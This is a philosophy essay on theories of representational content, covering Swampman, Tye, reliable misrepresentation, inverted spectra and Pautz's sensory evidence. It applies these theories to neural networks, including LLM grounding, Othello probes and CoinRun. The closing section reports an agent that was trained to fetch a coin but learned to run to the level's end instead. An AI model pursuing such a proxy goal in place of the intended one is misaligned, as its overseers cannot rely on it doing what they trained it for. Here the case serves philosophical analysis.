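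Piccinini can say that a damaged heart fails to make the contribution that hearts regularly make. That judgment requires other hearts for comparison, and the population he has in mind may extend into the past. Swampman's heart belongs to no such population unless we count him among humans because of his physical structure. If Swampman had formed with a weak heart, and we compared it only with itself, we would have to call it normal for his kind.

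A part can malfunction only if there is some standard for it besides what it can do now. The standard might come from the part's past, from other parts of the same type, or from what would be useful. Swampman clearly has only the last of these. *Proper Functionalism and the Organizational Theory of Functions* discusses two other theories of function in connection with a Swampman case from the theory of knowledge, where the question is whether his beliefs could be well founded. One is a broad version of the selected-function theory. The other is the organizational theory, on which a part's function is roughly what it does to maintain the system that maintains it. Both require some history, although on the organizational theory a few minutes of pumping might be enough to give Swampman's heart a function.

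### Two laboratories

Richmond (2025), in *What really lives in the swamp?*, agrees with Millikan that we can't learn what representation is by treating Swampman as an example of it. He thinks we can still use Swampman to find out what scientists' explanations depend on, by removing one feature and checking whether the explanations still work.

Neuroscientists reason this way when they study damaged brains. If people with damage to a certain area can no longer recognize objects but can still reach for and grasp them, the area probably isn't needed for reaching. This conclusion is about undamaged brains, and nobody objects that a damaged brain belongs to a different kind. Similarly, researchers learned how toads catch real prey from their responses to cardboard.

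Richmond imagines sending Davidson to one laboratory and Swampman to another. Neither team knows which one it has. Both teams scan their subject's brain, test his memory and perception, and model how he finds his way around, using the idea of representation wherever it helps. The models would presumably predict both subjects' behavior equally well. If so, explanations in terms of representation don't depend on selection history. Teleosemanticists often say that we should define representation by its role in science, and Richmond concludes that this rule commits them to not defining it by history.

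A teleosemanticist might answer that Swampman would already have learned a few things by the time he reached the laboratory, so Richmond supposes that he arrives sooner. Richmond also considers the reply that cognitive science explains successful behavior, and that Swampman can't succeed at anything because selection has given him no goals. Richmond answers that scientists can explain why someone gets from one place to another more often than he would by chance, whether or not evolution gave him that goal.

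This is the most convincing use of Swampman, because it doesn't rely on anybody's reaction to the story. But suppose each team finds a map of Davidson's neighborhood in its subject's brain. The first team can explain why the map fits the streets, since Davidson learned his way around them. The second team can explain how Swampman uses his map to get home, but not why it fits the streets, because that is a coincidence. Richmond would say that this is a question about how Swampman acquired his abilities, which Richmond sets aside. Whether he is entitled to do so depends on whether we need the idea of representation partly to explain why representations are usually accurate.

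Even if Richmond is right, his argument doesn't show which non-historical account is correct. Both teams could agree that a certain cell represents faces and still disagree about whether it represents only faces or anything that looks like a face.

### Tye's two standards

In *Inverted Earth, Swampman, and Representationalism* (1998), Tye tried to give Swampman experiences without giving up evolution's role in ours. In a passage that Peters quotes, he points out that Swampman will do well in some conditions and badly in others. If light bent strangely and Swampman kept misjudging the shapes and sizes of things, he wouldn't survive long. Tye therefore proposed that content is fixed by the conditions a creature or system was designed to operate in, if it has a design, and otherwise by the conditions in which it happens to be settled, if it functions well there for long enough.

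The phrase "for long enough" causes trouble because Swampman hasn't functioned well for any length of time when he forms. Either he feels nothing at first, or what he feels now depends on how well he functions later, so that if he died on his first day, he would never have felt anything. Tye could avoid both results by requiring only that Swampman *would* function well if he stayed where he was.

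Peters objects that this standard makes consciousness depend on irrelevant facts. Suppose the first animal with state R goes into R when a harmless slithering creature comes near, and wastes energy by fleeing. R doesn't help the animal function well, so it has no content, and the animal isn't conscious of anything. If the slithering creatures then caught a disease that was deadly to the animal, fleeing would become useful and R would become a conscious experience, though nothing in the animal had changed. Tye could reply that the whole animal has to function well, not each of its states, and that it can do so despite one wasteful habit. But an animal on the borderline of functioning well might still gain or lose all its experiences because of a disease in another species.

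Block raised a different problem, which Speaks describes. Swampman lives on Earth for some years, then is given the color-inverting lenses and taken to Inverted Earth, where he settles down and functions well. By Tye's second standard, the brain state that a blue sky used to cause in him comes to represent yellow, so the sky must come to look yellow to him without his noticing. The human traveler avoids this result under Tye's first standard, but that standard doesn't apply to Swampman.

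In his 2000 book, Tye gave Swampman the same optimal conditions as us, which are seeing on Earth without lenses, so Swampman misperceives the yellow sky just as the human traveler does. This is reasonable, though limited, since Swampman's eyes worked for years without the lenses before anyone put them in.

Speaks asks whether Tye could say the same about a duplicate who forms on Inverted Earth with the lenses already in place. Suppose lightning there creates an exact copy of the human traveler, and the two look up at the yellow sky. The table shows what their shared brain state represents, and what the earlier Swampman's represents, once all three have lived on Inverted Earth for many years.

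| Who is looking | Conditions of design | Conditions where settled and functioning well | Conditions without lenses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human traveler | Blue | Yellow | Blue |
| Swampman from Earth | No content | Yellow | Blue |
| Duplicate formed with lenses | No content | Yellow | Blue |

With two standards, Tye has to use the first column for the traveler and the second for her duplicate. The sky would then look blue to her and yellow to the duplicate, although they had identical bodies and lenses and were looking at the same sky. People want to say that Swampman has experiences because they think physical duplicates must feel the same. Anyone who thinks so will also think that the sky looks the same to the traveler and her duplicate.

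The last column avoids this result, but only if there is a reason to treat the duplicate's lenses as an obstruction rather than as part of its eyes. When Bain imagined a species that had evolved with such a layer over its eyes, he counted the layer as part of them. The duplicate's eyes and lenses came into existence at the same instant, so neither history nor design provides such a reason. Comparing how well the duplicate sees with and without the lenses doesn't provide one either. In creatures whose color vision is regular enough for Block's story, the lenses swap colors without merging any, so the duplicate could distinguish as many surfaces with them as without them.

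Tye might defend the two standards as versions of one idea, that content depends on the conditions in which a kind of creature does well. For us, these would be the conditions in which our ancestors did well, and for Swampman, the conditions in which he himself does well. But the human traveler also does well on Inverted Earth, for decades. If doing well is what matters, the only apparent reason to put her ancestors' success above her own is that the sky would otherwise come to look yellow to her. This suggests that Tye chose the standards to fit the cases, the first to give the right answer about the traveler and the second about Swampman.

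According to Peters, Tye later changed his mind and agreed with Dretske that Swampman isn't conscious. This lets Tye use design as the standard for every creature, but it also means that Swampman would feel nothing even if he burned his hand and cried out.

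## Errors that a whole population shares

Since Galileo's time, some philosophers and scientists have thought that nothing is really colored. On their view, a tomato reflects some kinds of light more than others, but the redness that seems to cover its skin isn't there. If they are right, everyone who has looked at a ripe tomato has made the same mistake, even in good light with healthy eyes.

Mendelovici calls this kind of error reliable misrepresentation and compares it to an aptitude test that gives the same student the same score every time but measures something other than aptitude, such as parents' income. *Why tracking theories should allow for clean cases of reliable misrepresentation* (Mendelovici 2016) gives a more exact definition. A state R reliably misrepresents a property P for a creature if R represents P, the creature is wrong every time it uses R to attribute P to something,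 and R occurs regularly in some type of situation.

Her argument doesn't require colors to be an actual case. It runs roughly as follows:

1. For all we know, a state could be wrong every time although it is useful, has a dependable cause and goes on in the same way for many generations. (She calls these "clean cases".)
2. On a tracking theory, a state can't be wrong in the circumstances that fix its content, or in others of the same type.
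3. In a clean case, the state does occur in circumstances of that type.
4. So tracking theories exclude something that we have no right to exclude, and they are false or at best incomplete.

Constant error can be harmless if it is consistent, so Premise 3 is less surprising than it may seem. You can find your car in a crowded lot by looking for its redness even if it isn't really red, as long as it looks the same each time. Similarly, even if nothing were really sweet or bitter, it would still help us that sugars cause one experience and many poisons cause another.

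### What each account can allow

On a statistical account, a state R can't represent F if F is never present in the population when R occurs. P(F | R) is then zero, so F can't be the thing most likely to be present, and R doesn't raise its probability either. A smaller group within the population can still share an error. If the probabilities are calculated over the whole species, animals on an island without predators might have only false alarms all their lives.

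Tye's formula allows more shared error, because optimal conditions never have to occur. In a valley where the fog never lifts and there are foxes but no dogs, everyone's S could represent a dog and be wrong every time. But we already see tomatoes in good light, so if nothing red causes our state in that light, Tye's formula implies that the state doesn't represent redness. He could reply that conditions would be optimal only in a world that contained colors. Mendelovici considers a similar defense of Fodor's theory and doubts that colors would affect us even in such a world, since our visual states evolved to respond to reflected light.

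As the alarm example showed, error can be very common on Millikan's theory. Artiga (2014), in *Reliable Misrepresentation and Teleosemantics*, gives the real case of cockroaches, which run when fast-moving air reaches the fine hairs at their rear. He adds that a toad raised in a laboratory on moving pellets would misrepresent them as flies all its life, and that if flies became extinct, every toad would always be wrong. (This assumes that the toad's signal represents flies. If it represents food, a nutritious pellet makes it accurate.)

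An error that a whole population shares need not last. Suppose our ancestors lived among colored things, and the colors then disappeared. Our color states would be wrong at first, but they would still help us find fruit. Once selection had preserved them because they respond to reflected light, they would represent something about the light or the surfaces that reflect it. Artiga points out that this change could take centuries.

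Mendelovici also describes an error that could go back to the beginning of a species. Suppose that by chance there has never been nectar in a certain direction from any hive, but something regularly makes bees do the dance for that direction. By the mapping rule, the dance represents nectar there, so it has always been false. Millikan's theory can allow this because other dances have been true under the same rule. Mendelovici doesn't count it as a clear case. By contrast, if nothing is colored, all our color experiences are false, and Millikan's theory can't allow a whole system of representations that has never been right.

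### Whether a theory of content should allow more

Artiga agrees that teleosemantics excludes such a system but doesn't see why this is a problem. If a state represents whatever explains why selection kept it, it can't represent one thing while something else explains its selection. So he thinks Mendelovici has only restated the theory. She answers that even an immediate consequence of a theory can be false, and gives two reasons for rejecting this one.

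Mendelovici's first reason concerns explanation. Someone who lifts a dictionary may expect it to be just as hard to lift on the moon. Perhaps the experience represents heaviness as a property of the dictionary itself, although it tracks a relation between the dictionary and the Earth. This would explain both why people can recognize the dictionary by its weight in the dark and why they are wrong about the moon. A tracking theorist can reply that the experience correctly represents how hard the dictionary is to lift on Earth, and that the mistake is assuming it will be the same elsewhere. Mendelovici grants that there are other explanations, but she thinks a theory of content shouldn't exclude hers in advance.

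Her second reason is that tracking theories make it too easy to prove that things exist. We have experiences of redness, and these experiences are useful. If a tracking theory is true, it follows that red things exist or once existed, and we can conclude this without examining any objects.

Artiga replies that scientists reason in much the same way. Some psychologists think evolution gave mammals a fear of spiders. Their critics object that only 0.1% of the 35,000 kinds of spider are poisonous. Both sides assume that the fear could have evolved only if there had been enough dangerous spiders. Philosophers have likewise argued that the concept of a carburetor can't be innate, because there were no carburetors when our ancestors evolved.

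Mendelovici compares his defense to the "I'm Psychic Theory", on which a person imagines something if and only if it is true. If she accepts this theory, it is trivial for her that whatever she imagines is true, but that doesn't entitle her to predict the future by imagining it. Similarly, we need a reason to think that redness explains the selection of color vision, even though nobody denies that whatever explains it must have existed.

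Artiga answers that we need science to find out which property our experiences represent, because we can't tell by introspection. If it turned out that color experiences had never tracked anything, he would say they weren't representations, and so weren't mistaken either. He admits that this view isn't attractive.

If "redness" means the way of reflecting light that our states have responded to, then tomatoes are red, and the proof that red things exist is harmless to teleosemantics. If it means the simple quality that seems to cover the tomato, teleosemantics implies that our experiences don't represent that quality at all, whether or not it exists. Mendelovici therefore needs independent evidence that they do represent it. There is probably no such evidence for a cockroach's alarm. But for our own experiences there is at least the way tomatoes look to us, which is hard to dismiss for anyone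 who thinks that phenomenal character is content.

### Crossed wires

On Inverted Earth, the traveler's surroundings change but the traveler's brain stays the same. The older inverted spectrum thought experiment, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy traces to John Locke, instead involves people who live in the same surroundings but have different internal states.

Ripe tomatoes cause one brain state, T, in most people, and grass causes another, G. Suppose a mutation rewires some people so that tomatoes cause G and grass causes T. They learn to call tomatoes "red", and they stop at red lights and pick ripe fruit as well as anyone. Some philosophers have tried to prove that nobody could have an inversion that never showed in behavior, but Littlejohn, in *On the Coherence of Inversion*, argues that the same reasoning would also lead to false conclusions.

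Tye says the people with crossed wiring misperceive colors. Their visual system evolved to be in T when it detected red and in G when it detected green. Tomatoes put them in G, so their experience represents tomatoes as green. Tye can allow that they are wrong all their lives without anyone finding out, because their wiring departs from their visual system's design.

The philosopher Jason Ford replies that selection can't have designed us for one wiring rather than the other. Selection favors one trait over another only if it helps its owners survive and reproduce better. The two kinds of color vision lead to identical behavior, so neither has this advantage.

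But selection can keep a trait for what it does without favoring it over every alternative. Most snails have shells that coil to the right. Left-coiling shells might have protected them equally well, but right-coiling shells persist because they protected snails. So Tye could drop the claim that selection favored the usual wiring and say instead that T represents red because red things actually caused T when color vision helped our ancestors.

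Ford tests this answer by supposing that when color vision first appears, one group acquires the usual wiring and another the crossed wiring, and both do equally well for a million years. Neither wiring is older, more common or more successful, so if the whole species has a single design, Tye has no grounds for saying which group misperceives.

If we apply an account based on actual causal history to each group separately, T represents red in the first group, because it helped when something red was present, and green in the second, because it helped when something green was present. Both groups therefore see tomatoes correctly. But if phenomenal character is content, tomatoes also look the same to both groups, since T in the first and G in the second both represent red. So we avoid having to say which group is wrong, but only by denying that their experiences differ. Someone who already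 holds that Swampman and Davidson differ in experience, despite having identical brains, should be able to accept that.

On a teleosemantic account, tomatoes look green to the first person born with a rare mutation that crosses his color wiring. They cause state G in him, and G helped his ancestors when they saw green things. His descendants inherit the crossed wiring, and in them G leads to ripe tomatoes. After enough generations, G represents red in them, so tomatoes look red to them even though their brains respond to tomatoes exactly as his did.

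Tye could prevent this by counting the history of the whole species. If 1% of people have crossed wiring and everyone sees red things equally often, red things cause T 99% of the time, and the minority still misperceives. But in Ford's case the figure is 50%, so this history gives no reason to say that T represents red rather than green. And if the descendants of the first mutant became a large enough majority for long enough, the people with the original wiring would be the ones who misperceive.

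### Loudness, color and smell

Adam Pautz rejects tracking theories of experience, but he doesn't find the inverted spectrum a convincing objection to them, because a case that we can conceive of may still be impossible. In *No problem*, David Hilbert and Colin Klein defended tracking intentionalism against some of his earlier arguments, though they said they don't believe it is true. Pautz (2014) replied in *Ignoring the real problems for phenomenal externalism* that both sides had missed the best argument against it, which comes from decades of research on the senses.

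If phenomenal character consists in representing the properties that our states track, then experiences should resemble each other as those properties do. Pautz's *Naïve Realism v Representationalism* argues that they often don't, but that they do resemble each other as the underlying brain activity does. For example, a sound that becomes ten times as intense seems only about twice as loud, and total activity in the auditory system rises in the same compressed way. Pain depends on the strength, size and duration of a stimulus in a complicated way, but it rises linearly with the firing rates of certain neurons.

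For color, Pautz cites a 2016 study in which Bohon and colleagues recorded from cells in V4, a visual area of the brain, in macaque monkeys. When they arranged the responses by similarity, the responses formed a circle in the order of the color wheel, with light and dark versions of each hue side by side, whereas wavelengths of light form a line. In *How Can Brains in Vats Experience a Spatial World?*, Pautz adds that blue looks more like purple than like green, although blue things, if anything, reflect light more like green things do. Brouwer and Heeger found that human V4 also responds in similar ways to colors that look alike.

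Smell is perhaps the clearest case. One form of the molecule carvone smells of spearmint, and its mirror image smells of caraway. Conversely, the review *What Does the Human Olfactory System Do* reports that molecules from five different structural classes all smell musky.

Gottfried, Winston and Dolan (2006), in *Dissociable Codes of Odor Quality and Odorant Structure in Human Piriform Cortex*, tested whether the brain's main smell area responds to an odor's chemical structure or to how it smells. Subjects sniffed two odors in a row while a scanner measured their brain activity. The odors smelled of either lemon or vegetables, and chemically they were either alcohols or aldehydes. If a region encodes a feature that the two odors share, it should respond less to the second. The back part of the area responded less when the smell was repeated, while the front part did so when the chemical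 type was repeated.

*Indistinguishable odour enantiomers* compared electrical responses to mirror-image molecules. A pair that people couldn't tell apart produced different responses in the nose but similar responses in the brain. The two forms of limonene, which people can tell apart, produced significantly different brain responses in 12 healthy participants.

Some of these results count more against tracking theories than others. A tracking theorist can say that the experience represents something two molecules have in common if they smell the same, and the difference between them if they smell different. She has difficulty with degrees of similarity, as when an alcohol smells more like an aldehyde than like another alcohol.

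The match with the brain also depends on which brain area we look at. According to *Single‐Neuron Responses to Odor‐Related Words in the Human Amygdala*, recordings from single human cells indicate that the main smell area mostly encodes which chemical is present, while the amygdala and hippocampus reflect how it smells. On any theory, we should expect a match somewhere in the brain, since people couldn't report a difference between two smells if it made no difference to their brains. So Pautz's argument depends mostly on the poor match with the outside world.

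### Looking for a better match

A tracking theorist can try to improve that match by choosing a more complicated external property. If loudness doubles whenever intensity goes up tenfold, it grows roughly as intensity to the power 0.3, since 10^0.3 is about 2. For sounds with intensities of 1, 10 and 100, intensity to the power 0.3 is about 1, 2 and 4. So perhaps our experience represents this property rather than intensity itself.

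But tracking gives us no reason to prefer the new scale. A state that covaries with a sound's intensity covaries just as well with the square, logarithm and 0.3 power of that intensity, because none of these can change without the others. The word "because" in Tye's formula doesn't single out the new scale either. Although we could remove a red thing's radioactivity and keep its color, we can't remove a sound's intensity and keep the 0.3 power of that intensity.

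Pautz illustrates the problem with two imaginary species that detect the same external properties but process the signals differently. Suppose that when a sound becomes ten times as intense, activity in the auditory system doubles in one species and quadruples in the other, and that each species judges loudness accordingly. Both track the same intensities, so a tracking theory implies that the sound is equally loud to both, but it seems much more likely that the loudness differs between them.

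Smelling of lemon probably goes with some complicated property of molecules. Pautz quotes a researcher who wrote in 2018 that no model could predict the quality of a smell from a molecule's chemical features, but neural networks have since become fairly good at this. However, these networks learned from people's descriptions of smells. The molecules that share the property may be ones that only a nose and brain like ours would group together, in which case our responses explain the grouping.

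Naive realists, who think that experience puts us in direct contact with the properties of things, have another reply. Many of them already hold that colors are objective properties over and above ways of reflecting light. *In Defense of the Armchair* argues that this view can readily explain Pautz's findings, and that they give its holders no new reason to abandon it. On this view, blue could resemble purple even if blue and purple things reflect light very differently. A tracking theorist could borrow this idea, but she would have to accept these colors in addition to the properties that physics describes, and she would still have to say that Pautz's two creatures have the same experiences.

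The blog post *Wide Representationalism (About Qualia)* objects that Pautz's argument applies only to theories on which a state's content depends on its causes, not to those on which content depends on how the creature uses the state. Smell may be a good case for use-based theories, since *Olfaction, valuation, and action* argues that the olfactory system turns information about molecules into dimensions that suit an animal's needs. Pautz replied that use-based theories can't give experiences precise enough contents. This is plausible for colors, since people see far more shades than they have different ways to respond to them.

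Some philosophers have recently proposed that a state's causes determine only the general kind of property it represents, such as color. The state then represents whichever color's structure most closely matches its own internal structure. For example, orange looks like a mixture of red and yellow, while red doesn't look like a mixture of anything. Imagine a species with eyes like ours but different wiring further in. Orange things put its members in the state that red things cause in us, and they describe these things as having an unmixed color. This description fits the modified theory, which implies that they experience red, but not Tye's theory, which implies that they experience orange.

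But the things they look at really are orange. On the modified theory, every member of this species is therefore wrong about them every time, even in good light and with a visual system working as it evolved to. So although Mendelovici aimed her argument at tracking theories, a theory that still uses tracking can allow a clean case of reliable misrepresentation, because tracking no longer determines the whole content.

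### Content without phenomenal character

Pautz's evidence about how things look, sound and smell to people conflicts with holding both that phenomenal character is content and that tracking fixes content. Pautz keeps the first claim and gives up the second, at least for experience. He thinks an experience represents what it does because of what happens in the brain, but also that this kind of representation is irreducible. If so, we can't explain it without mentioning content, and his account fails the third test we began with.

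Others give up the first claim. Papineau holds in *Responses to Mendelovici, Pautz, and Byrne* (2023) that what an experience is like depends only on the person who has it, and that it represents things in the world only because it happens to occur with them in that person's environment. On this view, a state in V4 could represent a way of reflecting light while the brain alone determined how the color looked. Pautz's evidence doesn't count against this view, or against Millikan's and Neander's accounts of the toad, which aren't about experience.

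The evidence could still matter to someone who wants content to explain behavior. Suppose an animal learns that blue berries are good to eat and then tries purple ones before green ones. If its state represents only a way of reflecting light, that content doesn't explain the choice, because blue and purple berries needn't reflect light in similar ways. Even if the animal had no experiences, we would have to mention that blue and purple berries cause similar activity in its brain.

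## What the learned states of a neural network represent

Philosophers who apply theories of content to artificial neural networks mostly leave phenomenal character aside and ask what the networks' internal states represent. A network consists of many simple units joined by connections, each with a strength called a parameter. An input such as a picture or text sets off a pattern of activity, which passes through several layers of units and ends in an output. After training, the parameters stay the same from one input to the next, while the activity changes. Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, suggests that anything like the standing beliefs a person keeps while asleep would be in the parameters, and anything like a judgment she is making now would be in the activity. Most of the debate concerns the activity.

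### Training as selection

Training usually starts from random parameters. The network processes an example, a program scores the output, and each parameter w then changes by

Δw = −η × ∂L/∂w.

Here L is the loss, a number that is higher when the output is worse. The derivative ∂L/∂w is the rate at which the loss would rise if w increased, and η is a small positive number that sets the step size. This method is called gradient descent. Over many examples, it makes the network better at whatever the loss measures.

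In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Goldstein and Levinstein (2024) argue that training by gradient descent is selection of the kind teleosemantics needs. Parameter settings that reduce errors persist, much as traits that help organisms reproduce do, so a setting's function is what it does to keep the loss low. They acknowledge that mutations are random, whereas gradient descent always moves the parameters in a direction that lowers the loss. They don't think this difference matters, because both processes give a clear sense of a goal and of normal and abnormal ways of pursuing it.

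A more serious difference is that there is only one network, so nothing reproduces and no rivals die out. But anyone who accepts that learning can create functions has already given up the requirement of reproduction. On Garson's broader notion of selection, it is enough that training keeps some settings within one network and changes others.

Being kept through training isn't enough to give a parameter's value a function, though. If a parameter has no effect on the loss, ∂L/∂w is zero and the parameter keeps its random starting value (unless the training also shrinks unused parameters, as it often does). The derivative is also zero for a parameter that is already at its best value, but changing that value in either direction would raise the loss, and further training would undo the change. A teleosemanticist should probably attribute functions only to values of this second kind.

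The Swampman problem also arises for neural networks. One network's random starting parameters could, by an enormous coincidence, match another network's trained parameters. The forum post *Teleosemantics & Swampman* distinguishes things that some process has in fact optimized from things whose structure merely looks optimized. If only states that have in fact been optimized can have content, the untrained network's states represent nothing, although it gives the same outputs as the trained one. This matters little in practice, because people obtain such parameters by training a network or copying a trained one, and a copy exists because of what the original did.

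### Words or the world

Even if training gives a network's states functions, those functions may concern only text. A large language model first learns to predict the next token, a word or part of a word, in a huge collection of writing. The loss depends on which token comes next, not on whether the text is true.

Williams (2025), in *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?*, illustrates the difference with a model that completes "the capital city of Poland is" with "Warsaw". If Poland moved its capital to Kraków but hardly anyone heard about it, people would go on writing "Warsaw". The model's answer would still be a good prediction of what people write, but no longer a correct answer to a question about Poland.

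Goldstein and Levinstein reply to such doubts that representing the world could be an efficient way to predict words. For example, a model would continue a physics textbook better if it had some grasp of physics. This is plausible but may not settle the matter. The frog's snap succeeded only if there was food, whereas predicting "Warsaw" would have lowered the model's loss whenever the training text said "Warsaw", whether or not Warsaw was Poland's capital. On Millikan's theory, then, a model that has only learned to predict text seems to represent facts about text.

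Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023), in *The Vector Grounding Problem*, argue that a model can acquire functions that involve the world in a later stage of training, reinforcement learning from human feedback. In this stage, people rank the model's answers by standards that typically include truthfulness. A second network learns to predict these rankings, and its predictions serve as the reward for training the model further. They conclude that the model acquires the function of producing true statements, so a false statement is a failure. They think that examples in a prompt can also set a standard, such as matching color words to the right coordinates in a color scheme, but only while the model is processing that prompt.

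The difficulty about Warsaw arises here in another form. The people who rank answers reward what they believe, so if none of them had heard about Kraków, they would keep rewarding "Warsaw". Their approval usually goes with truth, but it is a more direct cause of the reward than truth is.

Grindrod (2024) raises two other doubts in *Large language models and linguistic intentionality*. First, a model could learn to predict text in a sophisticated artificial language whose expressions referred to nothing, so success at prediction doesn't require functions that involve the world. Second, he finds it odd that a fairly marginal procedure like human feedback should determine whether a model represents anything. GPT-3 outperformed earlier fine-tuned models on a range of language tasks before anyone had fine-tuned it.

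The second doubt is weaker than the first. On a historical theory, a trait can gain a new function without changing much. Feathers, for example, kept animals warm before they helped them fly. Grindrod's point still makes it hard to tell which of a model's states have gained a new function, since most formed during the first stage. But later training has also become less marginal. Chalmers describes systems that improved at mathematics through reinforcement learning on their own chains of reasoning. If a program checks the answer to a sum, the reward depends on whether the answer is correct, not on what people usually write or approve of.

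Grindrod thinks that a language model's outputs are meaningful because the words belong to a language that people already speak. This leaves open what the model's internal states represent.

### Shea's theory

Many of the philosophers who write about networks rely on the theory in Shea's 2018 book *Representation in Cognitive Science*. Shea begins with what a system achieves. An outcome counts as one of the system's tasks if the system produces it robustly, from a range of inputs and in a range of circumstances, and if some process has stabilized it. Williams lists three such processes: natural selection, contributing to an individual's survival, and learning from feedback. A state then represents a condition, roughly, if

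1. the state carries information about the condition, either by correlating with it or by belonging to a structure that mirrors it, as a map does;
2. the system's processing makes use of this information; and
3. this helps to explain how the system achieves its robust, stabilized outcomes.

A squirrel, for example, can reach a bird feeder from many starting points and around many obstacles, and getting food has stabilized this behavior. A brain state that correlates with the feeder's location and steers the squirrel there represents that location. Success helps to fix content on this account, as it does on Millikan's.

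Williams applies the theory to structures inside language models. In one study he discusses, the similarities among the patterns of activity that color words produced roughly matched the similarities among the colors. Such matches are easy to find, so he asks two further questions. The first is whether the model's processing is sensitive to the structure. If the neurons in a brain differed in color, their shades might happen to mirror something outside the brain, but nothing in the brain would respond to them.

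Merullo and colleagues found evidence of the right kind of sensitivity. When a model was about to output "Poland", it added a list of numbers to its activity at certain layers and then produced "Warsaw". When the researchers added the same list in other contexts, it tended to change "China" to "Beijing" and "Somalia" to "Mogadishu", but had no effect in 37% of cases.

The second question is whether the model succeeds because the structure matches the world or because it matches how people use words. The answer depends on what training stabilized, as in the Kraków case.

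Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, proposes four conditions close to Shea's, but they require only robust behavior, not success. A map of Toronto is still a map of Toronto when someone holds it the wrong way round and reliably gets lost. One could answer that the people who drew the map got its content from somewhere else. Still, Yetman's version has the advantage that a researcher can apply it without knowing how the network was trained.

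In *Origins of Objectivity* (2010), Tyler Burge argued that theories built from information and function attribute representation far too widely. Dretske's bacteria swim down into the sediment because their magnets respond to the magnetic field and this response helped their ancestors. In Burge's view, saying that a state of the bacterium represents the sediment and may be true or false adds nothing to this explanation. He also thinks that usefulness differs from accuracy and that selection favors only usefulness. He holds that representation begins with perception, which is distinguished by constancy, such as the toad's ability to register an object's real size at different distances.

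People who study networks often use the word "represent" at least as freely as Burge feared. In *Use and usability*, Baker, Lange and colleagues (2026) describe a common usage on which a state represents anything it carries information about. On this usage, your heart rate represents your excitement. Chalmers is willing to say that a thermostat represents the temperature.

Shea's requirement of robustness partly answers Burge. If a system always responds to one stimulus in one way, we can explain the response by mentioning only the stimulus. But the squirrel's many routes have nothing obvious in common except where they end, and Yetman points out that an explanation in terms of muscles and nerves would be different for each route. The representation therefore adds something to the explanation. This may not satisfy Burge, who wanted more than usefulness. He could add that networks have a strange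 origin. *The Presupposition Problem in Representation Genesis* (2026) describes language models as the first highly sophisticated systems to arise without anything resembling the perception, development or evolution that we associate with representation in animals.

### What a probe shows

Researchers often use a probe to find out what information a network's activity carries. A probe is a separate classifier that takes the activity as input and learns to predict some feature of what the network is processing.

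The best-known example involves the board game Othello. Two players take turns placing black and white pieces on a board of 64 squares. A move is legal only if it traps a line of the opponent's pieces, which then change color, so a player must know the whole position to tell which moves are legal. Kenneth Li and colleagues (2022) trained a network on lists of moves such as "F5 D6 C3", without telling it the rules or showing it a board. It learned to predict legal moves. According to Goldstein and Levinstein, when the researchers left one of the four possible opening moves out of the training data, the network predicted legal moves equally well in games that began with that move.

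Li and colleagues then trained probes to classify each square as black, white or empty. The probes misclassified 1.7% of squares, or about one per board.

This doesn't show that the network itself keeps track of the board. The list of moves determines the position, so a powerful enough probe could extract the moves from the network's activity and compute the position from them. To rule this out, the researchers changed the activity so that a probe's output would be, for example, a white piece on a square that held a black one. The network then predicted moves that were legal on the altered board, even when no legal game could reach that position. Later stages of the network therefore seem to use the same activity that the probe reads.

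Li and colleagues had needed fairly complex probes, since simpler linear ones did much worse. In 2023 Neel Nanda and colleagues found that linear probes do very well at detecting whether a piece belongs to the player about to move or to the opponent. A black piece switches between these categories every turn. So the state that seemed to correlate with "black piece on e4" correlates more directly with "piece of the player to move on e4", and the complex probes had presumably been converting one into the other. Vafa and colleagues (2024), whose work Goldstein and Levinstein summarize, tested models on Othello, navigation and logic puzzles, and found that models can do well on the existing tests even though their internal models differ in coherence.

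Baker and colleagues explain why the simplicity of a probe matters. The signals that leave your eye carry information about which object you are looking at, but extracting it takes a great deal of further processing. If a linear probe can extract some information, other parts of the network could probably use it easily, but only interventions can show whether they do.

A successful probe establishes that a network's internal states covary with a feature over the examples the researchers tested. The Othello network illustrates what else each account of content requires.

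- A statistical account has to say which games count and compare "piece of the player to move on e4" with its rivals. One rival can't lose. If the network involves no randomness, each list of moves always produces the same activity, so "one of the lists that produce this state" covaries with the state perfectly. It reaches the maximum score that the rustle reached in the alarm example. The theorist must exclude such long disjunctions on other grounds.
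- Millikan and Shea need a fact about training as well as the fact that the network uses the state now. The state must have been kept because predictions succeeded when it matched the position. This seems true of the Othello network, since the position determines which moves are legal.
- Neander requires that what a perceptual state represents be among its causes. A computer can generate lists of legal moves without any physical board, and an abstract position doesn't cause anything. On her theory the network's state would probably represent something about the moves in the list.
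- Tye needs a set of optimal conditions. If these are ordinary legal games, then the researchers' intervention takes the network outside them, much as an electrode in the walker's brain would, and the altered state misrepresents the position.

*How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) suggests a more direct way to read content from a network. If a simple causal model describes the network's computation, a group of units represents whatever the matching variable in the model stands for. In one example, two units together represent that two faces have the same expression. But the method assumes that the network's inputs and outputs already have content, so another theory must explain that content before the method can be used to work out what the states in between represent.

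Comparing networks with one another doesn't determine what their states represent either. According to the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, large networks come to treat the same pairs of inputs as similar because they all approximate one underlying reality. Landau and Keren (2026), in *The Concept of Representation in ML*, object that a similarity in how two networks organize their inputs doesn't settle what any state in either network represents. They also cite a follow-up study showing that larger networks offer more chances for accidental matches, and that much of the similarity disappears after correcting for this.

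### The agent that ignored the coin

In the game CoinRun, a character starts at the left of a level, runs and jumps past obstacles, and earns a reward by touching a coin. Langosco and colleagues (2022) trained an agent, a network that chooses the character's actions, on levels where the coin was always at the right-hand end. The agent became good at getting the coin. When the researchers then put the coin elsewhere, the agent generally ignored it and ran to the right-hand end.

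The behavior alone doesn't show what states the agent has. An agent that kept moving right and jumped at obstacles would behave much the same way without representing the coin or the end of the level. To compare the accounts, we will assume that the agent has a state K, which occurs when the end of the level comes into view and makes the agent head there. A coin elsewhere doesn't trigger K. We will also assume that the coin is at the end in one in 20 later levels.

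| What fixes the content | What K represents | Is K accurate when the coin is elsewhere? |
|---|---|---|
| Frequency in training | Undecided between the coin and the end | Undecided |
| Frequency in use | The end | Yes |
| What earned reward (Millikan, Shea) | The coin | No |
| What the agent was causally sensitive to (Neander) | The end | Yes |
| Optimal conditions (Tye) | The end | Yes |

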